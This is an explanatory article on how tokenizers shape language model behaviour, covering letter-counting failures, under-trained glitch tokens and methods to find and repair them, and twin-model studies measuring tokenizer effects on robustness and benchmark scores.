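The question "How many r's are in strawberry?" is so well known that a model may answer it correctly without being able to count letters. It could have learned the answer from discussions on the internet, or its developer could have trained it on the question deliberately.

Several observations from 2025 and 2026 fit this suspicion. The blogger minimaxir (2025) put the strawberry question to various models many times, and nearly all of them answered correctly every time. But GPT-5 Chat was often wrong when asked how many b's are in "blueberry". Rabe and colleagues found in November 2025 that the leading models answered the original question correctly but could fail on slight variations. Made-up words, misspellings and an added parenthesis led versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to give wrong answers. These examples were picked from a few attempts, so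 they don't show how often the models fail.

On 28 April 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could now count the r's in "strawberry". Users soon found that it miscounted those in "cranberry", which also has three. TechRadar's *ChatGPT anunció que por fin puede superar la sencilla prueba* (2026) describes a quick check in which GPT-5.5 counted three in "strawberry" and two in "cranberry". The article suggests that the fix may cover only specific cases. That is plausible, but one failure does not prove it, because the two words may also differ in their tokens and in how often people discuss their spelling.

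Language models can still fail the famous question of how many r's are in "strawberry". Dataconomy (2025) reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 answered two, though a single answer can depend on the model's version, its settings and chance. *Google's AI may be smart enough to write code, but spelling?* (Divya, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Google's search summaries wrongly stated that "Google" contains an "f". The company acknowledged that counting within words was a known challenge for language models.

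Reasoning usually helps, because the model can write out the letters before counting them. But familiarity with the normal spelling can interfere with this too. In a forum thread from early 2025, *How many rs in strawberrry*, a Gemini reasoning model was given the word with an extra r, spelled out the normal "strawberry" instead, and counted three. *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) includes another model's reasoning about the same misspelling. That model listed the letters correctly and found four r's, but it kept returning to the normal word and at one point wrote that "strawberry" has two.

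In 2026, smaller open models still count letters poorly when they have to answer immediately. The evidence for the leading models is mostly anecdotal and doesn't give reliable error rates, with or without reasoning. GPT-4o's near-perfect scores with reasoning in 2024 suggest that newer reasoning models should have little trouble with ordinary words. Unusual spellings may remain harder, because the model has to copy the actual spelling rather than the most likely one.

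Training on a test question can create the same false differences and false agreements as tokenization. Two models that count letters equally badly will seem to differ if only one has learned the answer for "strawberry", and will seem to share an ability if both have. Testing the models on a large set of less familiar words makes either mistake less likely.

Testing with new words doesn't fully solve the problem if a developer has trained the model on that type of question. Xu and Ma trained Llama 3 on 10,000 examples of letter counting, and its accuracy on new examples rose from 34.6% to 70.4%. Yet its accuracy in counting all the letters of a word fell from 74.6% to 64.4%, and in counting the distinct letters from 57.8% to 35.0%. A test with only the trained type of question would have made the model's grasp of spelling seem much improved.

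### A spelling task and a meaning task

A reliable difference in letter counting between two models can support a claim about spelling, but it does not by itself show that one model lacks information about the word's letters. That model might have the information and still miscount. Asking both models to spell the word out helps separate these cases. If both spell it correctly and only one counts correctly, the difference lies in finding or adding up the letters.

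These errors are not evidence about what the word means to the models. Xu and Ma had models classify the sentiment of film reviews and Twitter messages with the words split into individual letters. Accuracy dropped only a little from normal text and stayed well above chance. So the same kinds of models that miscounted letters could still extract meaning from text split into letters.

To find out whether two models differ in spelling, meaning or both, researchers can ask about the same word in two ways:

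- **Spelling:** How many times does the letter n occur in the word cinnamon?
- **Meaning:** Does the word cinnamon name a spice, a tool or a river?

Suppose models A and B are each asked "How many n's are in cinnamon?" and "What is cinnamon?" The correct answers are three and a spice. In both questions, "cinnamon" follows a space and has no quotation marks or capitals, so each model should receive the same tokens for it both times. If A answers both questions correctly and B answers "two" and "a spice", the segmentation did not keep B from recognising the word. The models differ on a spelling task, which is no reason to infer that the word means something different to each of them.

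One easy question about meaning can't show that two models have the same concept of a word. Most models would know that cinnamon is a spice, even if they differed about its taste, origin or uses. A proper comparison needs many words and harder questions about meaning, such as which of two spices is more similar to cinnamon. If the models also differ on those questions, their concepts may differ, but the evidence for this is their answers about meaning, not their miscounted letters.

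## What happens when a word is a token the model hardly saw in training?

A model that miscounts the letters in "cinnamon" can still know that cinnamon is a spice. But some tokens occurred so rarely in a model's training text that the model doesn't know what they mean. Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins drew attention to such tokens in a 2023 blog post about "SolidGoldMagikarp", a single token in GPT-2's vocabulary. They tested this by asking a model to repeat the string, which is easy with normal tokens. When Li, Liu and colleagues gave OpenAI's text-davinci-003 the same task in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024), it answered "Distribute".

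Tokens that cause such output are called glitch tokens, though some studies use the term very broadly. An under-trained token is one that occurred rarely or never in the model's training text, regardless of the output it causes.

### How a vocabulary gets tokens that the model never learns

Developers build the tokenizer before they train the model, often from a different and smaller collection of text. A string that is common in the first collection but rare in the second gets a token that the model hardly ever sees in training. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, consider this the main cause of under-trained tokens apart from vocabulary size. For example, GPT-NeoX 20B and OLMo 7B use the same tokenizer, but GPT-NeoX, which was trained on the same collection as the tokenizer, had 10 confirmed under-trained tokens, while OLMo, which was trained on other text, had 175. The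 token "SolidGoldMagikarp" caused problems in GPT-J and Phi-2, which use GPT-2's tokenizer, but was not among the confirmed cases in GPT-2.

A single document can create such a token. The tokenizer of StarCoder2, a model for programming, was built from public text, and Land and Bartolo traced several of its under-trained tokens, including "Ostschwizertütsch", to one file with solutions to a word game in Swiss German dialects.

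Other under-trained tokens are left over from BPE's merges. To build "TheNitromeFan", GPT-2's tokenizer first has to build "TheNitrome". The shorter token stays in the vocabulary, but the longer one replaces it whenever "Fan" follows. If the string rarely occurs without "Fan", the network rarely receives the token "TheNitrome". Llama 2's under-trained token "gepublic" is a similar leftover, from the Dutch word for "published".

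Some vocabularies also contain tokens that the tokenizer never produces from any text, such as more than 1,400 emojis Cohere added by hand to its Command R models. These tokens waste space but can't affect a comparison of answers, because they never appear in a tokenized test item.

### Finding the tokens in the embedding table

Land and Bartolo look for signs of missing training in the embeddings. Most models have two embedding tables, one for reading tokens and one for scoring possible next tokens. Training adjusts a token's row in the first table only when the token occurs in the input. If it never occurs, the row keeps its small starting values, or shrinks further if the developer uses weight decay, a common setting that pulls parameters towards zero throughout training. A row of unusually small length therefore suggests that the token received little or no training.

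This doesn't work for models that use one table for both purposes, because training then adjusts every row at every step. But it pushes all the tokens that are never the right answer in much the same direction. Land and Bartolo start from tokens that are certain to be unused, such as placeholders that the developer reserved for later. They average these rows to get a reference vector u, and compute for every token i with row E<sub>i</sub>

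d<sub>i</sub> = 1 − (E<sub>i</sub> · u) / (‖E<sub>i</sub>‖ ‖u‖)

The distance d<sub>i</sub> is 0 if the row points in exactly the same direction as the reference, so a low value is suspicious.

Neither measure has an obvious cutoff, so the second stage tests the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary on the model itself. It uses three very repetitive prompts that would lead a model to repeat almost any normal token. One describes a device that copies its input and shows about twenty examples of it copying the token. Land and Bartolo count a token as confirmed if the model gives it a probability below 1% on all three prompts.

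The method could be checked on OLMo because its training text is public. The embedding measures closely followed how often each token occurred in that text, even among common tokens. When the prompts were run on 49,575 tokens, nearly the whole vocabulary, 191 tokens failed. Testing only the 993 most suspicious tokens found 175 of those 191.

The table shows some of their results. The shares follow from their counts.

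| Model | Confirmed / tested | Share of vocabulary | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 / 993 | 0.02% | FFIRMED |
| Llama 2 7B | 20 / 639 | 0.06% | Mediabestanden |
| GPT-2 XL | 67 / 999 | 0.13% | RandomRedditor |
| Gemma 7B | 800 / 5,117 | 0.31% | stockfotografie |
| GPT-J 6B | 200 / 999 | 0.40% | SolidGoldMagikarp |
| Llama 3 8B | 556 / 2,540 | 0.43% | krvldkf |
| Gemma 2B | 3,161 / 5,117 | 1.2% | ICTOGRAM |
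| Qwen1.5 32B | 2,450 / 2,966 | 1.6% | ForCanBeConvertedToF |

The typical share was 0.1% to 1%. The figure for Qwen1.5 is probably too low, because 83% of the tested tokens failed and more failures are likely just beyond the 2% cutoff. The two Gemma models have the same vocabulary but very different numbers of failures, so the tokenizer alone doesn't determine which tokens a model can't handle.

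These models date from 2024 or earlier. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites user reports of similar behaviour in the newer GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. These reports show odd output, but not whether an under-trained token caused it.

### Clusters, activations and uncertainty

Later methods search for tokens that cause failures, whatever the reason. Precision and recall measure how well they do this. Precision is the share of reported tokens that really cause failures, and recall is the share of all failure-causing tokens that the method finds.

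Li and colleagues noticed that glitch tokens tend to have similar embeddings. Their tool, GlitchHunter, links every token to its 50 nearest neighbours and divides the resulting network into clusters. It tests a 5% sample of each cluster, discards the clusters that look normal, and repeats the process on the rest until nothing changes. On eight models, it averaged 99.44% precision and 63.20% recall, in about a fifth of the time needed to test every token.

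*GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) detects glitch tokens from a model's activations instead of its embeddings. It asks the model to repeat a random tenth of the vocabulary, then trains a classifier to tell from the activations which tokens the model failed to repeat. The classifier screens the remaining tokens, and GlitchProber retests each one it flags. The reported precision is 100% because the retest is the same task that defines a glitch token. On the same five models, recall was 64.47% for GlitchProber and 26.52% for GlitchHunter. GlitchHunter's recall was much higher in its own study, which suggests that recall depends heavily on the models and the test.

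GlitchMiner looks for tokens that make the model uncertain. It measures this with entropy, the quantity that exposed GPT-3.5's guessing at the fourth digit of a sum. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, ask the model to repeat a token t<sub>0</sub>, compute the entropy H of its next-token probabilities, and calculate how H would change if the token's embedding e moved slightly. This gives an estimate for nearby tokens without running the model on each:

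H(t) ≈ H(t<sub>0</sub>) + ∇H(t<sub>0</sub>) · (e<sub>t</sub> − e<sub>t₀</sub>)

The tool estimates H for the 32 nearest neighbours, tests the eight with the highest values, and continues from the most uncertain of these. On average across ten models, 612 of its first 1,000 candidates and 980 of its first 2,000 were glitch tokens, roughly 10% more than earlier methods found. These hit rates were measured before any retest, so they aren't comparable with GlitchProber's 100%.

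The studies also disagree about how many glitch tokens there are. For Llama 2 7B, Land and Bartolo confirmed 20. Li and colleagues' results for the chat version imply about 2,300, and Zhang and colleagues counted 6,425, a fifth of its vocabulary. Li and colleagues included any token that the model could not repeat, spell or measure in characters. Zhang and colleagues tested only repetition, but they prompted the model with a single plain request instead of many examples.

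Most of the tokens in the larger counts are probably not under-trained. One of Li and colleagues' cases is "wurden", a common German verb form that Llama 2 repeated as "werden". Models also struggle with the spelling and length of ordinary words, for the reasons that apply to "strawberry". Only Land and Bartolo check for signs that training missed a token, so only their figures are much use for estimating how common under-training is.

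### Repairing a token by splitting it

A tokenizer could in principle avoid a glitch token by splitting the same characters into other tokens. The simplest way is to delete the merge rule that creates the glitch token. Tang and colleagues tried this on Qwen3.8-27B, where it fixed 41% of glitch tokens but broke 6.5% of normal ones. Deleting the rule for "rastructure", for example, stopped the tokenizer from building "Infrastructure". Because normal tokens are far more numerous, the total number of failures rose.

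GlitchPatch leaves the tokenizer and the network alone and replaces only the faulty token, after the tokenizer has done its work. It prepares a replacement for each glitch token in advance:

1. It lists the ways of spelling the string with normal tokens, using the whole vocabulary and not only the pieces from which BPE built the token.
2. It ranks them by how often the model fails on the individual pieces and on neighbouring pairs, and keeps the best eight.
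3. It drops any candidate that fails one of three basic tests (repeating, spelling and measuring the string), then scores the others on twelve more varied questions of the same kinds.
4. It checks the winner on four further questions and stores it only if the model passes them all.

The score in the third step is

U = N<sub>fixed</sub>/12 − 2 · N<sub>broken</sub>/m − 0.02 · Δ/8

where N<sub>fixed</sub> is the number of questions that the replacement fixes, N<sub>broken</sub> the number it breaks, m the number that the model passed with the original token, and Δ the number of extra tokens. A replacement needs a score above 0.05 and may add at most eight tokens. When the model is in use, the system only has to look up each token in the stored list.

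Tang and colleagues tested GlitchPatch on ten open models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral, GLM and DeepSeek families. It fixed 80.5% to 91.0% of glitch tokens, with a mean of 85.1%. Normal tokens kept their IDs, so none of them got worse. Three methods that alter the network itself fixed fewer glitch tokens. The best, GlitchCleaner, averaged 70.7%. GlitchProber, which also repairs glitch tokens by pushing their activations towards normal values, averaged 24.6%, although its developers had reported 50.06% on the five models they tested.

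The 85.1% success rate applies to a broader group than under-trained tokens. Tang and colleagues use the same definition as Li and colleagues, which covers 12% to 20% of each vocabulary. In Llama 3.1 8B it covers 22,026 tokens, about forty times as many as Land and Bartolo confirmed as under-trained in Llama 3 8B. Some of the repairs may have worked only because a word is easier to spell when the model receives it in smaller pieces. When Tang and colleagues counted only tokens that the model could not repeat, the rate was still 82.2%.

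### Was the concept there all along?

The replacement doesn't change the network, so if a question about a name requires the concept and the model answers it correctly only after the replacement, its earlier mistake was an access failure.

A model can copy a made-up word that means nothing to it, so the 82.2% on repetition shows only that the new tokens convey the characters. Questions about what the word refers to are more informative. Tang and colleagues asked five models about entities whose names contained glitch tokens, using 2,000 entities for each model, and another language model judged whether the answers were factually relevant. The share of relevant answers rose from 43.7% to 69.3%.

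Part of this rise could come from guessing. Suppose a model receives "PostalCodesNL", one of the under-trained tokens in GPT-4's vocabulary, as Postal/Codes/NL. It could say something relevant about Dutch postcodes without ever having seen the string. Two cases are harder to explain this way:

- In Tang and colleagues' main example, a model took "fortawesome" for a game about building forts. When it received "fort" and "awesome" separately, it correctly described a library of icons, although these pieces suggest a fort much more than icons.
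- Li and colleagues asked text-davinci-003 about Nitrome, a game studio. It answered properly when the name arrived as Nit/rome. When they removed the space after "The", the tokenizer produced the single token "TheNitrome", and the model wrote about curry dishes.

In both cases, the model had apparently learned the concept from text in which its name was tokenized differently, so only the token was faulty. But these are only two examples, and the average rise of 25.6 percentage points doesn't show how many of the other recovered answers are like them.

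If splitting a glitch token differently doesn't fix it, that is only weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, because another split might work. On three models, undoing the last merge fixed 38% to 44% of glitch tokens, whereas GlitchPatch's search fixed 85% to 89%. Someone who only undid the last merge would therefore miss about half of the tokens that another split could fix. Some tokens can't be tested this way at all. In Qwen3.8-27B, 5% of the glitch tokens had no usable alternative split, mostly because they were already single bytes or very short pieces.

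Other strings were rare in the training text under any spelling. The model then had little chance to form a concept of what they name, and changing how the string is split into tokens cannot supply one. If a second model was trained on plenty of text about the same thing, the two models really differ in that concept, because of their training text, not their tokenizers.

### One bad item in a small profile

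A single unrecognised word can lead to a wrong match between concepts, as with "Dihydrogen" in the ratings of chemical substances. An under-trained token shared by two models can also make them look alike.

Suppose three models rate the games of ten studios for playfulness, from 0 to 10. Nine of the studio names cause no problems, and the tenth is "TheNitrome". Model A's tokenizer splits this name into pieces that were common in A's training data. Models B and C share a tokenizer that keeps the name as a single token, which both models hardly saw in training. Both reply with nonsense, which the researcher records as 0. All the numbers in this table are invented.

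| Studio | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | TheNitrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| B | 8 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 0 |

The Pearson correlations with and without the last item are:

| Pair | Nine ordinary names | All ten names |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.80 | −0.09 |
| B and C | 0.00 | 0.67 |

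B agrees well with A but not at all with C on the ordinary names. Including one undertrained token reverses this, so a procedure that picks the highest correlation would match B's concept with C's.

A larger test reduces the damage only slowly. With a hundred items, made up of eleven copies of the nine ordinary items and one bad item, the correlation between A and B would still fall from 0.80 to 0.62. Much of the damage comes from recording nonsense as 0, which turns a missing answer into an extreme one. The middle column shows the figures when the bad item is left out for all three models.

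B and C falsely agree only if both fail on the same token, and models with the same tokenizer don't always do so. By Li and colleagues' broad definition, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shared 65% of their glitch tokens, while the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 shared only 34%. Shared failures are better evidence of a shared vocabulary than of a shared concept. Land and Bartolo used them to trace the origins of Mistral's "medium" model, whose tokenizer was not public. The model could not repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2, which fitted earlier indications that it was derived from Llama 2.

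How often glitch tokens matter depends on the test. Tang and colleagues ran their ten models on four standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, and 1.9% of the questions contained a glitch token, even by their broad definition. GlitchPatch had a replacement in 489 cases, and using it changed whether the answer was right in seven of them. But when the task depended on the string itself, the models failed at least one of three tasks (answering a question about the name, copying a sentence and completing code) for 70.7% of the glitch tokens. A comparison based on common nouns is therefore fairly safe, but one based on usernames, product names or identifiers from code could easily include a few glitch tokens.

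## How much does behaviour change when only the tokenizer differs?

An under-trained token affects only the test items that contain it, but a tokenizer splits every item into tokens. Comparing released models such as Qwen 3 and Llama 3 can't isolate the tokenizer's overall effect on behaviour, because their training and architecture differ too.

Such comparisons can make a weak model look good. When Altıntaş and colleagues gave released models questions with altered spelling and formatting, a small version of XGLM lost the least accuracy, only 9% on average. But it had answered just half of the unaltered questions correctly, so it had less accuracy to lose.

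Twin models are models trained alike except for the tokenizer. If their behaviour differs by more than chance would produce, the tokenizer must be the cause.

### Fourteen models with one design

Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen twin models, each with a different existing tokenizer. The vocabularies range from ByT5's 259 tokens, which represent text byte by byte, to about 256,000 tokens. All the models have the same layers, with about a billion parameters outside the embedding tables. Each trained on about 100 billion tokens of web text, 40% of it English and 15% each Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi.

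Two networks that start from different random values end up different even if they have the same tokenizer. To reduce this effect, the researchers merged the fourteen vocabularies into one list, gave every string on it a random starting embedding, and initialized each model with the embeddings for its own tokens. A token such as "the" therefore started with the same embedding in every model that had it. The layers above the embeddings also started the same in every model.

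The test began with 40 easy multiple-choice questions, such as "The capital of France is", which native speakers translated into the other four languages. There were also about 65 questions on elementary mathematics and science. The researchers then altered the questions in ways that change the tokens but usually keep the meaning. They added typing errors, wrote Farsi in Latin letters, typed Turkish as if on an English keyboard, or replaced ordinary letters with decorative Unicode ones. This produced about 5,000 items. They measured the effect as a relative drop:

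drop = (accuracy on unaltered questions − accuracy on altered questions) / accuracy on unaltered questions

The table gives the results for all fourteen tokenizers. Drops are relative, so a model that falls from 80% to 60% has a drop of 25%. "Technical notation" includes molecules drawn with text characters, and "styled letters" covers decorative Unicode and similar formatting.

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Accuracy, unaltered | Average drop | Drop, technical notation | Drop, styled letters |
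|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 76% | 17% | 10% | 51% |
| XGLM | 256,000 | 86% | 22% | 29% | 11% |
| BLOOM | 251,000 | 83% | 22% | 11% | 57% |
| ByT5 | 259 | 80% | 22% | 29% | 53% |
| Comma | 64,000 | 84% | 22% | 29% | 61% |
| mBERT | 110,000 | 83% | 24% | 22% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | 85% | 24% | 33% | 55% |
| GPT-2 | 50,000 | 84% | 25% | 35% | 53% |
| Phi-3 | 32,000 | 86% | 25% | 22% | 55% |
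| Gemma-2 | 256,000 | 86% | 26% | 36% | 57% |
| Qwen-3 | 152,000 | 88% | 26% | 29% | 57% |
| Llama-3.2 | 128,000 | 87% | 26% | 30% | 59% |
| Aya | 255,000 | 84% | 26% | 38% | 58% |
| Tekken | 130,000 | 85% | 27% | 43% | 54% |

Only the differences between rows, not the drops themselves, can be due to the tokenizers, because an altered question has different characters as well as different tokens. Even the twin that reads single bytes lost 22%. The differences in the accuracy column are probably too small, because the researchers kept only questions that more than 70% of the models answered correctly.

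The clearest difference is in the last column. XGLM's tokenizer converts decorative letters into ordinary ones before splitting the text, so its twin lost very little accuracy, while every other twin lost more than half. The conversion also means that a model with this tokenizer can't write decorative letters.

Small changes in notation could also have large effects. All fourteen models recognised "m^3" as a unit of volume. Only eight did when it had dollar signs around it, as in the typesetting language LaTeX, and only two did when the 3 was also in curly brackets.

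TokenMonster had the smallest average drop, which Altıntaş and colleagues attribute to its consistency. For example, many tokenizers have separate tokens for "hello" with and without a space in front, but TokenMonster treats them alike. But its twin also had the lowest accuracy on unaltered questions. Multiplying each twin's accuracy on those questions by the fraction left after its average drop gives a rough accuracy on altered questions, which is between 62% and 67% for all fourteen twins. TokenMonster's twin is at 63%, so it was less affected by the alterations but not noticeably better at answering altered questions.

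The other thirteen average drops lie between 22% and 27%. To measure the effect of chance, the researchers trained the Llama-3.2 version three times from different random starting values, and the drops were 24%, 26% and 27%. Most of the differences between these thirteen tokenizers are therefore not much larger than those between repeated runs. The researchers report that most differences are statistically significant, but they trained most of the models only once, so a significant difference between two models could still come from chance variation between training runs.

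### Elementary arithmetic

The mathematics questions varied more. The researchers asked them in all five languages, and the number that each twin got right can be worked out from the published accuracies, which fit a set of 21 questions. These are the counts for five of the tokenizers:

| Tokenizer | English | Farsi | Turkish | Italian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya | 14 | 13 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
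| Gemma-2 | 17 | 8 | 11 | 17 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 19 | 12 | 13 | 18 | 16 |
| Llama-3.2 | 17 | 14 | 9 | 17 | 14 |
| Qwen-3 | 20 | 15 | 13 | 16 | 14 |

With so few questions, a gap of two or three could easily be chance. But the twin with Gemma-2's tokenizer got 17 right in English and only 8 in Farsi, while the twin with Aya's tokenizer did about equally well in every language. The Gemma-2 twin would rank above the Aya twin if they were compared in English, and well below it in Farsi.

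Digit chunking doesn't explain these results. The tokenizers of Aya, Gemma-2 and Qwen-3 split numbers into single digits, yet their twins got 14, 17 and 20 of the English questions right. GPT-4o and Llama-3.2 group digits in threes, and their twins scored in the same range. This isn't surprising, because grouping matters most for long numbers and the questions were elementary. Altıntaş and colleagues left out harder mathematics because models of this size were too inconsistent at it, so their results don't contradict the large effect of commas on GPT-3.5's long additions.

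Writing numbers as words, such as "fifteen" for "15", had a more consistent effect. It lowered accuracy in English by 35% on average, with drops ranging from 28% for TokenMonster to 41% for Qwen-3.

### Equal tokens or equal text

Models can't be identical in everything except the tokenizer. Some tokenizers split the same text into more tokens than others, so researchers can equalise either the number of training tokens or the amount of training text, but not both. Altıntaş and colleagues equalised the number of tokens, so the model with the ByT5 tokenizer was trained on only 100 gigabytes of text, while the model with the Gemma-2 tokenizer was trained on 471.

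They matched tokens rather than text because equal text would mean different numbers of training steps, which also affects performance. Developers also usually plan training by the number of tokens. But this choice creates a problem for comparing concepts, since a twin trained on a quarter as much text may have learned less about a topic simply because its training text included less about it.

To check their choice, the researchers trained four more models on the same text. The model with the Comma tokenizer now needed 170 billion tokens, compared with 105 billion for the one with the Llama-3.2 tokenizer.

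| Tokenizer | Accuracy, equal tokens | Accuracy, equal text | Drop, equal tokens | Drop, equal text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 84% | 86% | 22% | 24% |
| Gemma-2 | 86% | 81% | 26% | 24% |
| Llama-3.2 | 87% | 87% | 26% | 23% |
| Qwen-3 | 88% | 81% | 26% | 25% |

The paper concludes that the amount of text doesn't explain the differences in robustness. The average drop was about the same with equal tokens as with equal text, but the order of the tokenizers changed. Comma had the smallest drop of the four with equal tokens, and Llama-3.2 had the smallest with equal text. The Llama-3.2 model trained on almost the same text and the same number of tokens both times, in a slightly different order, yet its drop changed by three percentage points. With that much variation, four models can't show whether the choice between equal tokens and equal text affects the ranking.

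The fourteen twin models also differ in size, from 1.3 to 2.3 billion total parameters, because larger vocabularies need larger embedding tables (Lopardo, Salim and colleagues, 2026, *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*).

### Dozens of tokenizers in one network design

*TokEval* largely avoids the difference in vocabulary size by giving each of its own 44 tokenizers about 128,000 tokens. These tokenizers differ in the algorithm that builds the vocabulary, the rules for splitting text beforehand, and the text the vocabulary is built from. Each one, like the existing tokenizers of Llama 3 and Mistral-Nemo, was used with a 24-layer network of about 1.27 billion parameters. One set of models was trained mainly on ordinary language, and a smaller set on mathematics and program code.

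The purpose was to find out whether properties of a tokenizer predict how well a model will do, which would save developers from having to train a model for every candidate. One of these properties is how well the tokenizer aligns digits by place value. The measure compares the tokenizer's cuts in a number with the cuts that grouping in threes from the right would make. Precision P is the share of the tokenizer's cuts that are in the right places, recall R is the share of the right places that it cuts, and the score combines them:

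F<sub>1</sub> = 2PR / (P + R)

In 8302080, the right places are after the first and fourth digits. The three main ways of splitting the number would score as follows:

- **Threes from the right (8/302/080):** Both cuts are correct, so F<sub>1</sub> is 1.
- **Single digits:** The six cuts include both correct ones, so P is 1/3, R is 1 and F<sub>1</sub> is 0.5.
- **Threes from the left (830/208/0):** Neither cut is correct, so F<sub>1</sub> is 0.

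Tokenizing numbers as single digits gets a mediocre score even though it gives each token a clear place value. The measure therefore shows how closely a tokenizer follows one particular scheme, which is not quite the same as how well it suits arithmetic.

Of the 14 properties in the main comparison, only digit alignment correlated significantly with how well models predicted program code, measured in bits per byte (lower is better). The correlation was −0.62, so models with better digit alignment tended to predict code better. Digit alignment was also the only property that correlated significantly with scores on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence in a pair. That correlation was −0.51, so models with better digit alignment tended to do worse on the grammar test.

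*TokEval* suggests that the correlation between better digit alignment and lower BLiMP scores seems to reflect the tokenizers' algorithm, since grouping digits properly is unlikely to harm a model's grammar. Five of the tokenizers use the UnigramLM algorithm. None of them has a token with more than one digit, so all five have the same middling alignment score of 0.483. Their models had some of the best BLiMP scores, from 82.4% to 84.1%, while models whose tokenizers aligned digits perfectly got 81.3% to 81.6%. Leaving out just one of the five UnigramLM tokenizers makes the correlation non-significant. The main comparison doesn't include a test of arithmetic, so it can't show whether digit alignment helps there, where it would be most expected to.

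Even where a tokenizer does affect scores, a single comparison may not reveal it. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, analysed models from the same project with 85 tokenizers on BLiMP, a set of school mathematics problems and two programming tests. The scores varied across tokenizers only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much as between repeated runs. If these figures compare standard deviations, and the variation across tokenizers includes the run-to-run noise, the tokenizers account for a share of the variance equal to

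1 − 1/1.2² ≈ 31% at the low end and 1 − 1/2.4² ≈ 83% at the high end.

On the noisiest test, then, most of the difference between two such models would be due to chance. A researcher who trained one model per tokenizer and compared them once could easily mistake noise for an effect of the tokenizer.

For multiple-choice questions, Schaeffer and Koyejo also separated the probability that a model answers with any of the listed options from its preference among those options. Across 49 models, which covered all fourteen tokenizers from Altıntaş and colleagues, changing the tokenizer mostly changed the probability of answering with any listed option. A behavioural profile that records which option a model prefers should therefore depend less on the tokenizer than one that records the raw probability of each answer.

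### Differences between languages

An average over languages can hide opposite effects, since a fixed-size vocabulary with more tokens for one language has fewer for the others. In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) trained 123 models with 54 tokenizers and tested them separately in 31 languages. In every language, the models' ability to predict text varied more between tokenizers than between repeated runs. Scores on a grammar test did too in 21 of the 24 languages it covered.

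The tokenizer's effect was still small compared with the differences between languages, which accounted for 99.4% of the variance in text prediction. The measure counts bytes, and some scripts need more bytes per character, so much of that variance is unrelated to how well the models know each language, and the useful comparisons are within one language.

Of the 54 tokenizers, 16 came first in at least one language, but none came first in all of them. The average Kendall's τ between two languages' rankings was 0.418, so the rankings put two tokenizers in the same order about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings.

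Languages with less training text were more sensitive to the tokenizer. Leaving a language out of the text used to build the tokenizer made prediction worse in every language, and tended to do more harm to those with little training text. Yet giving these languages a larger share of the tokenizer's text also made prediction worse for them. *TokEval*, which found something similar, suggests, without testing it, that the extra tokens for a rare language seldom occur in the model's training text, so their embeddings receive little training. This would be a milder form of the problem with under-trained tokens.

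### Predicting the effect from the tokenizer

Lopardo and colleagues looked for a simple property that determines a tokenizer's effect, which researchers could then correct for when comparing models. They studied 159 models, including the fourteen twins and two other groups of models that differ mainly in their tokenizers, and compared 29 tokenizer properties with results on 48 benchmarks in nine languages. Some properties predicted performance in one group of models or one language, but none did so reliably, and combining them didn't help. One new measure, of how well tokens correspond to natural units of language, correlated with performance in English and Turkish in one group, but in the opposite direction from what they expected.

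Vocabulary size also explained little. Among the fourteen twins, its correlation with average performance was significant only for Italian. XGLM, BLOOM and Gemma-2 all have about 250,000 tokens, but their twins were spread across the ranking. Performance on spelling tasks was only weakly related to performance on other tasks, so a tokenizer that makes letters easier to count won't necessarily make a model better overall.

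Meister and colleagues had more success using nine properties measured separately for each language. They correctly predicted 89% of the time which of two new tokenizers would lead to better text prediction. The two results are compatible because Schaeffer and Koyejo found that text prediction and performance on benchmark questions were only weakly related across tokenizers. No formula yet estimates, from the tokenizers alone, how much of a difference between models' answers is due to the tokenizer.

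### The size of the differences

The fourteen twins show roughly how far behaviour can differ without any deliberate difference in data or architecture. Lopardo and colleagues found that the best and worst twins differed by 4.5 percentage points in average performance within a language (3.4 to 8.0 depending on the language). The gap could be much larger on single benchmarks. On ANALOGICAL, a test of analogies, the worst twin got 36% right and the best 82%. Chance probably contributed to this gap, since it is the largest among dozens of benchmarks. Still, two models with nearly equal averages could behave quite differently across benchmarks.

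The differences seem smallest for ordinary text in a language that was common in training. All the twins answered at least 88% of the 40 unaltered English questions correctly, though the researchers had chosen questions that most of them could answer. The gaps were largest for styled letters, technical notation and arithmetic in other languages. A test set with many formulas or Farsi numerals is therefore much more likely to show false differences than one made up of plain English sentences.

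### From small models to large ones

Altıntaş and colleagues also trained the Llama-3.2 version with 300 million and 7 billion parameters. The average drop was 26% for the two smaller models and 22% for the largest, although accuracy on unaltered questions rose from 78% to 93%. In the largest model, the drop from typing errors and similar noise in English fell from 20% to 9%, but the drop from styled letters hardly changed. They conclude that tokenizer design matters more for robustness than model size or length of training.

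The experiment shows that larger models with Llama's tokenizer still have trouble with altered text, but not whether the gaps between tokenizers would remain at that size, because it included no otherwise identical 7-billion-parameter models with other tokenizers.

The released models suggest that much of the effect fades with more training. The average drop was 11% for Qwen3-8B and 13% for Gemma-2-9B, compared with 26% for each of the twins with the same tokenizers. Across all the released multilingual models, the drop on technical notation averaged 12%, compared with 28% for the twins. The drop on styled letters was still 46%, compared with 53% for the twins. The released models differ from the twins in many ways, but the tokenizers are the same, so something other than the tokenizer must have halved the drop.

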